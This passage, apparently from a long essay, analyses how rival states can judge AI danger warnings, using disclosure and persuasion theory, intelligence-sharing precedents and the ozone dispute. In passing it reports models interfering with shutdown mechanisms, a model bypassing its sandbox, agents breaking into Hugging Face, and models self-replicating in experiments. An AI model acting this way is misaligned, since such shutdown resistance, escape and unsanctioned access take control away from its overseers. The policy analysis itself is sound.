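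With AI, the most alarming evidence may be the most harmful to disclose, because proof that a model can do something very dangerous might teach others how to do it. Suppose the agency can show scores of 1 to 4 without loss but would lose 4 points by showing a 5. It then hides a 5. Silence could mean 1, 2 or 5, which average about 2.7, so an agency with a 3 or a 4 still shows its score, while one with a 2 stays silent. The usual inference that a silent sender has nothing alarming to show therefore fails when the score is a 5, and after silence Beijing should raise its probability of that score from one in five to one in three.

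A bluffer can also claim that its proof is too dangerous to publish. The receiver can test this claim by asking for something less hazardous, such as a private demonstration or the score without the method. A sender that refuses every safer alternative gives the receiver more reason to doubt it.

### Are people suspicious enough?

Unraveling also depends on the receiver assuming the worst when the sender stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether people do this. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. The theory predicts that senders will hide only the 1s.

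Senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers guessed too high when numbers were hidden, unless they got repeated feedback. These high guesses keep evidence hidden. For example, if senders hide 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, but receivers guess 2.5 when shown no number, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it than by showing it.

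Governments rarely get the feedback that corrected the players' mistakes, because they seldom learn what a rival left out. The direction of the mistake depends on what the sender wants. If an alarmist government withholds a reassuring test result, an overly trusting receiver will overestimate the danger. If a company that wants to avoid regulation withholds an alarming one, the same receiver will underestimate it.

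Silence from real companies is harder to interpret than silence in the game. Bertomeu and colleagues examined managers' voluntary earnings forecasts and found many that contained bad news, which managers in the standard models would have withheld. Bertomeu and colleagues conclude that the costs of disclosure vary widely between companies and that outsiders can't observe them.

### How states share secret evidence

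Intelligence agencies have long had to choose between proving a claim and protecting their secrets. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, study states that know another country has broken international rules but hesitate to reveal their sources and methods. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publicity would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan, but they kept the evidence private.

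During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington published its evidence of Soviet missiles, which won support at home and put pressure on Moscow. But in a March 1963 memo, the CIA complained that because of the disclosure, the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future."

An international organization can help solve this problem. In a draft chapter of their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson compare such an organization to a bank vault and describe three steps.

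1. A state gives its evidence to a few vetted staff, who store it securely.
2. The organization's experts compare the evidence with other sources. If the organization has inspectors, it can send them to the site.
3. The organization publishes its conclusions but not the secret details behind them.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains that intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other because the agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while the inspectors have the legitimacy to visit sites and confirm or disprove an accusation. He adds that sharing information between them is controversial but seems to have grown, particularly during the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) investigation of Iran's nuclear program.

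According to Carnegie and Carson, when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows from their theory. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the reforms, because the end of the Cold War, which they think helped make the reforms possible, may also have changed how many countries wanted nuclear weapons.

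A similar vault could hold the records of a dangerous AI test. Experts could examine the records there and announce only whether they support the warning. The skeptic would then have to trust the experts instead of the sender, which helps only if the experts' interests and errors are independent of the sender's.

Two problems from the nuclear case would remain. The first is that states decide what to put in the vault. Carnegie and Carson expect them to submit evidence against rivals and withhold whatever would embarrass themselves or their friends, so an American government might hand over alarming evidence about Chinese laboratories and keep quiet about American ones. The second is that secrets can leak. Carnegie and Carson argue that an organization doesn't need perfect secrecy, and one official told them that member states expected a few governments to spy on its computers. The system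 was still useful because most countries could not get in. That may be good enough for satellite photographs, but even one leak of the instructions for a dangerous technique could cause serious harm.

### Designing the test to get the answer

Even a sender that hides nothing can influence a receiver through its choice of test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted and chooses how to investigate, but must by law report all the findings honestly.

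With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- 30 are guilty, and the investigation points to guilt for all of them.
- 70 are innocent, and it points to guilt for 30 of these and clears the other 40.

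The result points to guilt in 60 cases, and the defendant is guilty in half of them. The judge's probability of guilt is then 50%, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions without lying, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

The judge's beliefs are correct throughout, but the prosecutor passes on just enough information to change the judge's decisions without making them right more often. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is again 70.

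For AI, the prosecutor is a developer or state that wants others to hold back, and the investigation is an evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can or will do. Evaluators decide how much freedom and encouragement the model gets, how many attempts it has and whether borderline behavior counts, and these choices affect how often a harmless model fails. If the sender chose these settings to suit itself, a state with a 30% prior that the model is dangerous and a 50% threshold for holding back would hold back 60% of the time.

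A sender can use this method to get the receiver to act at most p ÷ t of the time, where p is the receiver's prior and t is the higher threshold its posterior must reach before it acts. The limit holds because the receiver's posterior must on average equal its prior. The skeptical state discussed earlier, with a prior of 2% and a threshold of 5%, could be led to hold back up to 40% of the time. Its skepticism gives it limited protection because its threshold is also low.

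Developers who want to look safe can use the same method in reverse. Suppose a regulator thinks that 60% of models are dangerous and permits a release when the probability of danger is at most 50%. A test that clears every safe model and two-thirds of the dangerous ones would get 80% of models released, compared with 40% for a test that classified every model correctly.

Shared interests are less of a safeguard here than with cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the sender reveal less.

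### What better procedures repair

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal a result. A real sender might run many tests and publish only the alarming results. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests like the earlier one, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If there is no danger, the chance of at least one alarming result is still 64%. If the danger is real, such a result is almost certain. A single published alarm from this developer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of 12, and raises a 10% prior to 15% instead of 57%.

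Preregistration helps with this. The developer publishes its method, and what it will count as alarming, before it runs the test. The receiver then knows that the developer didn't pick the test or move the threshold after seeing the results. María Victoria Carro and her co-authors proposed such a protocol for AI, PREP-Eval, in a 2025 manuscript that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) asks for a looser version, in which developers publish in advance what evidence would suggest a substantial rise in risk but remain free to change their interpretation later. That freedom makes the proposal easier to accept but gives a skeptic less protection.

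Full reporting can reverse the meaning of a result. If the developer publishes all 20 tests and only one is alarming, this is strong evidence of safety, since a real danger would have triggered about 12. Outsiders also need enough detail to assess the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by Tegan McCaslin and her co-authors, aims to provide this for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It also names selective testing and disclosure among the problems in AI evaluation.

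The prosecutor could have adopted both remedies, announcing the investigation in advance and reporting every result, and still succeeded. To prevent that, the judge would have to choose the investigation. A skeptical state that picks the tests can ask for ones that separate dangerous models from safe ones, and can vary them so that the developer doesn't know the results in advance. But a state that wants to keep building may be tempted to choose tests that no model would fail. It's therefore better for the two sides to agree on a test, and on what each outcome would mean, before either knows the result.

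Openness about testing can also lead a developer to test less. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that when evidence is costly to gather, a visible testing process lets the sender commit to learning less. If outsiders can see that a developer ran no test, they can't suspect it of hiding the result. A receiver that demands full records should therefore also demand a minimum amount of testing.

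### Which AI evidence needs the least trust

AI evidence ranges from bare assertions to experiments that anyone can repeat. The table starts with the kind that asks for the most trust.

| Evidence | What a skeptic can check | What a skeptic must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion about a secret model | Almost nothing | That the model exists and behaves as described |
| Published system card | Whether the methods make sense | That the results are real and complete |
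| Shared logs | What the model did in the recorded runs | That the logs are genuine and typical |
| Supervised access | How the model responds to the skeptic's own tests | That it is the model the sender described |
| Experiment on an openly released model | The whole result | Nothing about the sender |

**Assertions.** In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and published the proofs. Any mathematician could check the proofs, but not whether the model had found them without help. A claim that a secret model is dangerous usually comes without even output that outsiders can check. Outsiders can't check Amodei's forecast of September 2026 either, because they can't test what a future swarm of agents will do.

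**System cards** are the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, cites a similar document, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Developers differ widely in what they include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that some may leave out sample questions for fear of revealing sensitive information. It also quotes a warning that evaluations give "a lower bound for potential capabilities". An honest alarming result is therefore easier to interpret than an honest reassuring one, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

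In 2025, Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, published transcripts of experiments in which some AI models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. Readers could see the exact instructions, which a summary would have hidden, and judge whether they had encouraged the behavior. Logs from a company's internal systems are harder to trust, because outsiders can't see the runs the company left out. If the company published a digital fingerprint of each log when it was made, outsiders could detect later editing, but not a log that was false from the start.

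**Supervised access.** OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company. A tester with access can follow up a strange answer and try situations that the developer didn't prepare for. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that sending a model questions and reading its answers is not enough for a rigorous audit. A foreign state would also have to worry that the developer had supplied a specially prepared model. Both examples involved American companies, and American developers are unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access to their best models.

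**Open models.** When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and experiment on it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and his co-authors trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect appeared in one of OpenAI's models and in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a laboratory in Beijing can repeat the experiment on a Chinese model without American cooperation.

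The evidence that requires the least trust is mostly about weaker models, since the most capable ones are usually secret or available only through their developers. A company could remove all doubt about a dangerous frontier model by releasing its weights, but that would also spread the danger. The practical course is to look for a milder form of the dangerous behavior in open models and demonstrate it there. Supervised access to the frontier model can then reveal whether that model shows the behavior more strongly.

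### From today's models to tomorrow's

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits published evaluations of AI and examines whether results for old models such as GPT-3.5 show what AI can do now. It recommends that researchers report exactly which version they tested and how they tried to draw out its abilities. Senders have a motive to be vague about dates. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, only the sender knows how old its information is. If certification costs anything, senders with fresh information may pay for it while those with old information keep quiet. A receiver should therefore assume that undated evidence is old.

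Danger warnings are mostly about future models, and experiments on present models can't settle what future ones will do. Amodei's forecast, for example, assumes that alignment won't improve as agents become more capable and that defenders won't be able to stop them. A skeptic can accept every detail of the OpenAI incident and still reject these assumptions.

Suppose two governments have repeated the same experiment and fully agree about today's models. A catastrophe requires three further events, each with an invented probability that is conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

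| Assumption | Skeptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Models gain the necessary abilities | 90% | 95% |
| The dangerous tendency survives better training | 50% | 80% |
| Defenses fail | 40% | 70% |
| All three | 18% | 53% |

To close this gap, the governments need evidence about the assumptions, and more demonstrations on present models would do little to provide it. They can get this evidence by repeating an experiment on increasingly capable models to see whether the tendency grows or fades. The sender can also publish a forecast for the next model before anyone has tested it.

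Suppose both governments agree that the next model has an 80% chance of showing the tendency if the tendency will survive better training, and a 20% chance if it won't. If the model shows it, the likelihood ratio is 4. The skeptic's probability that the tendency will survive rises from 50% to 80%, and its overall estimate of a catastrophe rises from 18% to 29%. If the model doesn't show it, the probability of survival falls to 20% and the overall estimate to about 7%.

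## Corroboration by third parties

A skeptical state that can't test a frontier model itself can look for a third party that has reached the same conclusion as the sender. This agreement is strong evidence if the third party's errors and interests are independent of the sender's, but adds very little otherwise.

If a source warns in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If three such sources warn and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, which raises a 10% prior probability of danger to 75%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 3 and the posterior is 25%.

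Many sources fall somewhere in between, doing some work of their own and taking the rest from others. Let c be the probability that a second source simply repeats the first, and let h and f be its hit rate and false alarm rate when it judges for itself. Once the first source has warned, a warning from the second adds a ratio of

(c + (1 − c) × h) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × f)

With c at 0.8, this is 0.98 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.14.

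| Chance that the second source repeats the first (c) | Ratio its warning adds | Danger, after both warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 50% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 41% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.14 | 28% |
| 100% | 1 | 25% |

It would take nine sources with a c of 0.8 to add as much as one independent source.

A second source that repeats the first can't contradict it, so one that disagrees and sees no danger must have judged for itself. The likelihood ratio for its report is (1 − h) ÷ (1 − f), or one-seventh, whatever the value of c, and the probability of danger falls from 25% to about 5%. A skeptic should therefore give full weight to disagreement from an organization that usually echoes Anthropic.

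Sources can also share an error without copying each other. Suppose several laboratories separately run the same test, and there is a 10% chance that the test has a flaw that makes every model look dangerous. Three alarming results then have a combined ratio of about 6 instead of 27. Adding more laboratories hardly helps, since the ratio never rises above 6.5. It falls after the fourth laboratory, because perfect agreement among fallible testers starts to suggest that the test is flawed. A laboratory using a different test would add much more.

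### Mediators, institutions and rival advisers

A third party's interests matter too, and a neutral party is not always the most believable. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, models a mediator who tells one side in a dispute whether the other would fight. A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent war has a reason to always say it would, because that makes the listener lower its demands. The listener therefore can't rely on the message. A mediator who shares the listener's aims would encourage it to press on if the opponent wouldn't fight, so the listener can believe this mediator's advice to hold back.

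Kydd compares two cases. In 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but they did not believe him, and he later wrote that his sympathy was with the British. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to give way over Kosovo. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milosevic could believe its warning that NATO might invade. According to Kydd, NATO had wanted a mediator biased against it for this reason. The comparison is not a clean test, since NATO was also bombing Serbia, and Milosevic may have concluded from Chernomyrdin's visit that Russia would not help him.

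A version of this problem arises with AI. If the cost of restraint, C, is 1 and the loss it averts, L, is 20, as before, Beijing will hold back only when the danger is above 5%. A neutral country without an AI industry might have a C of only 0.1, so it would want everyone to hold back above 0.5%. If it warned whenever it wanted restraint, Beijing would learn only that the danger was above 0.5%. A Chinese developer with the same C and L as Beijing would warn only above 5%, which is what Beijing needs to know. A third party that didn't care what Beijing did could also be honest, but few people are indifferent to a possible catastrophe.

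*International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* (Chapman 2007) makes a related argument about bodies such as the United Nations Security Council. Approval is more convincing when it comes from an institution that is reluctant to give it, for the same reason that a warning about AI is more convincing when it comes from an AI enthusiast.

Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2012), in *Information and International Institutions Revisited*, showed that the published equilibria of the formal model behind Chapman's argument are wrong, partly because the public in them fails to learn from the leader's choice to consult the institution or bypass it. In some of the correct equilibria, the institution's leanings make no difference to public opinion. Even so, a reluctant body's approval is more convincing if its standards don't depend on who approaches it or why. A skeptic should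 also give less weight to an approval if the company could have taken its evidence to a hostile reviewer but chose a friendly one.

Some data fit Chapman's view. *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020) describes a later study in which he found that American presidents gained more public approval from Security Council authorization when the Council's members usually voted differently from the United States.

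Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999) added a second adviser to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Both advisers know the exact danger and speak publicly, one after the other. If both want the receiver to overreact, consulting the more biased one as well doesn't help the receiver and can hurt. In one example, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. The milder adviser alone could convey four grades of danger, leaving the receiver with an average loss of about 0.008. In the equilibrium Krishna and Morgan describe for both advisers, the receiver still hears four grades, but the highest covers two-thirds of the scale and the average loss rises to about 0.025. A second American company with the same interests as Anthropic would likewise add little to Anthropic's warning, even if it knew as much.

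Two advisers biased in opposite directions are always better than one, unless both are extremists, in which case the receiver learns nothing from either. The 2001 version of *A model of expertise* adds that the receiver may learn the whole truth if the advisers can rebut each other.

Opposed parties are even more useful when they can prove what they know. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate a result that Milgrom and John Roberts published in 1986, that the full truth comes out if, for every possible truth, some party wants it known. The American agency in the earlier example has a danger score from 1 to 5 and wants Beijing to think it is high. Suppose Beijing naively takes silence to mean 3. The agency alone would show a 4 or a 5 and hide the rest, so Beijing would overestimate every 1 and 2. If a company has the same score and wants Beijing to think it is low, the company will show the 1s and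 2s, and Beijing will be right every time without having to be suspicious.

Corroboration works only if both parties have the evidence and neither can fake it. As Vaccari (2023) notes, a decision maker can rely on interested parties when they are well informed and would lose more than they gain by misreporting. AI companies that oppose regulation have good reason to rebut Anthropic, but they can't see its internal records.

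### Experiments on outside endorsement

Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, tested how outside support affects public opinion by asking Americans about a hypothetical US intervention in East Timor. Some respondents were told that both the Security Council and NATO backed it, which raised approval by about 24 to 27 percentage points, according to Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*. Approval rose among people who valued the institutions and among people who had little confidence in the president. Because the survey combined the two endorsements, it could not show the effect of either one alone.

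In December 2017, Grieco, Matsumura and Tago tested Security Council and NATO backing separately and together. They asked 2,017 American adults online about a plan by President Trump to protect civilians in northern Syria with a force of 20,000. Each respondent read that the Security Council supported the plan, that NATO supported it and would send troops, both, or neither. Average approval was 2.83 with the Security Council's backing, 2.92 with NATO's and 3.00 with both, where higher scores mean more support. All three averages were higher than the average with no endorsement, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

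Respondents may have treated the second endorsement as partly repeating the first, which would be reasonable because the United States, Britain and France belong to both bodies. Or they may have cared only whether anyone abroad approved, as Grieco and colleagues suggest.

| Confidence in President Trump | Share of respondents | Approval, no endorsement | Approval, both endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
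| None at all | 56% | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| Not much | 15% | 2.39 | 3.03 |
| Some | 16% | 2.52 | 3.17 |
| High | 13% | 2.83 | 3.22 |

Only the increases in the two middle groups were statistically significant. The people who trusted the president least hardly changed their views, whereas in the 2011 study, people without confidence in the president were especially receptive. The later sample was not representative of the country, and opinions of Trump may be unusually fixed. But if governments behave like these respondents, outside support will persuade the most skeptical governments least.

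Chu doubts that endorsements work by conveying information and concludes that people follow the groups they identify with. If endorsements worked by conveying information, approval from the Security Council should persuade more people than approval from NATO, because the Council has diverse members and a high bar for approval, while NATO tends to side with the United States. Chu found the opposite in the United States and Japan. Of 103 British members of parliament, 47% said they would be more likely to support an intervention approved only by NATO, and 21% said the same of one approved only by the Security Council. Among 1,839 Egyptians, neither body's approval had a significant effect, but the Arab League's approval raised support by almost 6 points.

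These experiments were about whether to use force, which is partly a question of values, whereas a warning about AI is more a question of fact. Still, Chu's results suggest that Chinese officials might believe a Chinese warning simply because it was Chinese. That would be a poor reason to believe it, but there are better ones.

### How Europe came to accept the ozone warning

The dispute over the ozone layer shows how skeptical rivals responded to an interested state's warning over more than a decade. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and urged other countries to follow.

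The European Community, a major producer and exporter, did much less. In 1980, it agreed to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% and capped production capacity at a level that left plenty of room for growth. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that Europeans suspected the Americans of using an environmental scare to cover commercial motives. This suspicion had some history, since Americans had raised ozone as an objection to supersonic airliners in the early 1970s, when Congress had just stopped funding an American one and Britain and France were building Concorde.

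The aerosol ban was a weak costly signal. American consumers were already turning away from CFC sprays, and other propellants were cheap. When the United States and its partners later proposed a worldwide aerosol ban, they were asking others to do what they had already done. Europe's counterproposal, a cap on capacity, would have cost Europe just as little. Skeptics also had a reason to wait because the US National Academy of Sciences had changed its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that provided for joint research but set no limits on CFCs.

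Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. The British government, which paid for these ground measurements, was among the main opponents of strict controls. American satellite data then showed the same loss. But none of this established the cause. No model had predicted the hole, and some scientists attributed it to winds or solar activity rather than chlorine.

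About 150 scientists from 11 countries then contributed to a joint scientific assessment, published in 1986. Its sponsors included three American agencies, two United Nations bodies, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry. In April 1987, modelers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, and ran their models on the same assumptions. The models agreed that continued growth in CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. They shared much of their chemistry, so their agreement was not fully independent confirmation, but Europeans could no longer attribute the forecast to American models.

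In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Historians disagree about what persuaded the Europeans. Benedick wrote that the negotiators deliberately set the Antarctic ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* that the hole influenced them anyway by making precaution seem more reasonable. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives more credit to the joint assessment, and Peter Haas gives more to a network of like-minded scientists who had influence in several governments.

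Other pressures had little to do with evidence. West Germany had a strong environmental movement and pushed the European Community toward cuts, which Britain and France resisted. Members of the US Congress threatened trade restrictions. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, publicly supported international limits in 1986, which some Europeans took as a sign that it had substitutes ready to sell.

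The timing suggests that America's restraint persuaded few skeptics, since European policy barely moved for years after the ban. That policy changed once Europeans had helped produce the evidence. The British government began to advocate deeper cuts only after 1987, when aircraft measurements over Antarctica tied the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs. In 1990, the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

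### Who could corroborate the AI warnings?

Anyone with the right instrument could measure ozone from the ground, but only a few companies can examine the most capable AI models. The closest counterpart to the ozone assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on AI. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own tests on models, as does METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Chinese universities and laboratories do similar research.

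| Source | Funding and membership | Access to frontier models | Why a Chinese skeptic might discount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain provides the secretariat; more than 30 countries and organizations nominate advisers | None of its own | Much of its evidence comes from American companies |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, no more than two of any nationality | None of its own | It reviews other people's findings |
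| British AI Security Institute | British government | Early access to some American models, by agreement | Britain is a close American ally |
| American Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Department of Commerce | Early access to some American models, by agreement | It belongs to the government of the leading AI power |
| METR | Mostly donations; American | Whatever companies allow | Its staff may share Anthropic's assumptions |
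| Chinese universities and laboratories | Chinese state and companies | Chinese models and open foreign ones | They may borrow American findings |

The *International AI Safety Report* is useful mainly as a check on reasoning. It can reject a badly designed experiment, but when it accepts a result from an American company's system card, it passes on the company's evidence. On such points, the report is close to a source with a c of 0.8. Bengio has also warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI since 2023, so a skeptic may suspect a high false alarm rate. But the report is hard to dismiss as an American product, because the senior advisers to the 2025 edition included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Washington declined to back the 2026 edition.

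That is even harder with the UN panel. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, two of them Chinese, in February 2026 over American opposition. If members from countries with AI ambitions resist alarming conclusions, a warning from the panel would be like an approval from Chapman's reluctant institution. But many members come from countries that would bear the risks of AI without earning much from it, which is the position of Kydd's neutral mediator. The panel's warnings will be most convincing if members from both groups support them.

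The government institutes can also add evidence. In August 2026, the British institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed its sandbox, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An official in Beijing might distrust a British test, but Moonshot can repeat it. The American center faces more distrust. In 2025, it published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as less capable and less secure than American ones, which is what a Chinese reader would expect an American agency to find.

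METR, which investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This removes one source of bias, but METR still depends on the companies for access. It also draws on the same community of safety researchers as Anthropic, so the two may make the same mistakes. METR's agreement with Anthropic is more informative when it rests on tests that METR designed, and its disagreement would be even more informative.

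### Warnings from Chinese sources

A Chinese laboratory has little to gain from helping the United States stay ahead, and an alarming result could bring regulation on the laboratory and its customers. Its warning is therefore closer to a statement against interest. The laboratory also tests different models with different staff, and Chinese officials can inspect its work.

Suppose an American warning has already raised Beijing's probability of danger from 10% to 25%. A Chinese laboratory then runs its own test and also warns of danger. If the laboratory is as reluctant to raise alarms as the enthusiastic adviser described earlier, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability to 77%. If the second warning comes instead from a Chinese commentator who mostly repeats American reports, with a c of 0.8 and the earlier hit and false alarm rates, the probability rises only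 to 28%.

Some Chinese research meets this standard. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly released models could create working copies of themselves without human help. Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90%. The team had given the models tools and told them to replicate, so the experiment did not show that they would try to do so unprompted. But the evidence did not depend on an American company's word, and other laboratories could repeat the experiment.

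In a broader assessment published in 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed its "red lines", although some had reached the zone below, which calls for stronger precautions. This should reassure a skeptic about the models of that time. It also makes the laboratory more credible, because a source that reports good news when it finds some is less likely to be repeating someone else's warnings.

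Official Chinese documents are weaker evidence than they look. China's cyberspace regulator oversaw a September 2024 safety framework stating that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) mentions a framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI, and an essay in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* went further in November.

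The first framework came out two years before Amodei's essay, so it wasn't copied from him, though Western researchers had been writing about self-replicating and power-seeking AI for much longer. It also stated only that such a future could not be ruled out. Governments plan for many unlikely disasters, and a careful regulator might well have written the same sentence if the danger were small. CNA (2026), in an article with the same headline as the one in The Straits Times, describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Still, the documents show that Beijing had accepted that AI could escape human control before Amodei asked anyone to slow down, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as an American invention.

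Chinese officials can be interested senders too. Hengesbaugh reports in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in September 2026 calling for a "comprehensive security barrier". Chen warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A security ministry gains influence from such a threat, and a model can be dangerous in American hands without being able to escape human control. The article therefore supports Amodei's claims about cyberattacks more than those about losing control.

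A Chinese warning merely repeats an American one if its only evidence is an American system card, incident report or forecast. The repetition is partial, and harder to spot, when a Chinese team runs its own experiment with an American test and so inherits the test's flaws, or when its members formed their views at joint meetings with Western safety researchers. A skeptic can ask what the Chinese source knows that the Americans did not, and whether it has ever disagreed with them.

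Silence from Chinese laboratories is weak evidence of safety. A company that found something alarming might keep it quiet to avoid regulators or protect its sales, and the state might prevent publication.

Thorbecke proposes direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information. These channels would help both sides prevent accidents, but they would also make later agreement between the two less informative, because each would have heard the other's view first. The researchers could avoid this by recording their own results and conclusions before comparing them.

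## Reputation and false alarms

A skeptical state can check how a sender's earlier warnings turned out. A sender that expects this has a reason to be careful, so when the two deal with each other repeatedly, a warning can carry weight even if it would carry none in a one-time exchange.

The political scientist Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states are often honest even with adversaries, because they want those adversaries to believe them in later disputes. A government that is caught bluffing over a minor issue loses the use of diplomacy for a while. It may then have to fight over a major issue that a credible threat would have settled. In one of her cases, the Korean War, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador in October 1950 that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington did not believe him,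 and Chinese forces entered Korea later that month. Sartori attributes the disbelief partly to earlier threats over Taiwan that China had not carried out.

A little arithmetic shows when this incentive is strong enough. Let v be what a sender gains each year from having others believe it, and let d be the chance that it will still need their trust a year later. If one exposed lie ends all trust, the sender will stay honest as long as its gain from the lie is no more than

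v × d ÷ (1 − d)

If v is 1, the limit is 9 when d is 0.9 but only 1 when d is 0.5. A state that expects AI to give it a decisive lead within a year or two is closer to the second case, because it may think it will soon no longer need its rivals' trust.

The punishment also has to last. A receiver can threaten never to believe a liar again, but when the next danger appears, both sides may gain from talking again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated games in which the players can drop a punishment that hurts them both. It finds that the receiver then always does worse than the best it could do with a firm threat. In the example above, a sender that expects forgiveness after two years would lose only 1.7 by lying, rather than 9.

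Some scholars doubt that countries acquire reputations in this way. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Later statistical evidence, however, shows a strong relationship between a country's past actions and its chance of facing a new dispute. Both findings concern resolve, and a country can have a reputation for resolve without having one for honesty.

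### Honest until a lie pays best

A good record is less reassuring when a hostile sender would have built the same one. In Sobel (1985), *A Theory of Credibility*, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy gives accurate information for a time to make a later lie more effective, then uses up its reputation by lying when it has the most to gain.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a similar case. A board fills a post for five terms. One candidate is dull and worth 0.5 to the board each term. The other is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board likes and 0 if he doesn't, and the board sees a one-in-three chance that he really favors that policy. For a single term, the board would choose the dull candidate. If the second candidate secretly prefers the other policy, he gets 3 for a term in office following his own policy, 2 for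 a term in office following the board's, and 1 for a term out of office, when he is free to do as he likes.

1. In the first three terms, the board appoints the risky candidate, and he pleases it whatever his real views are. The board learns nothing, and its probability that he is reliable stays at one in three.
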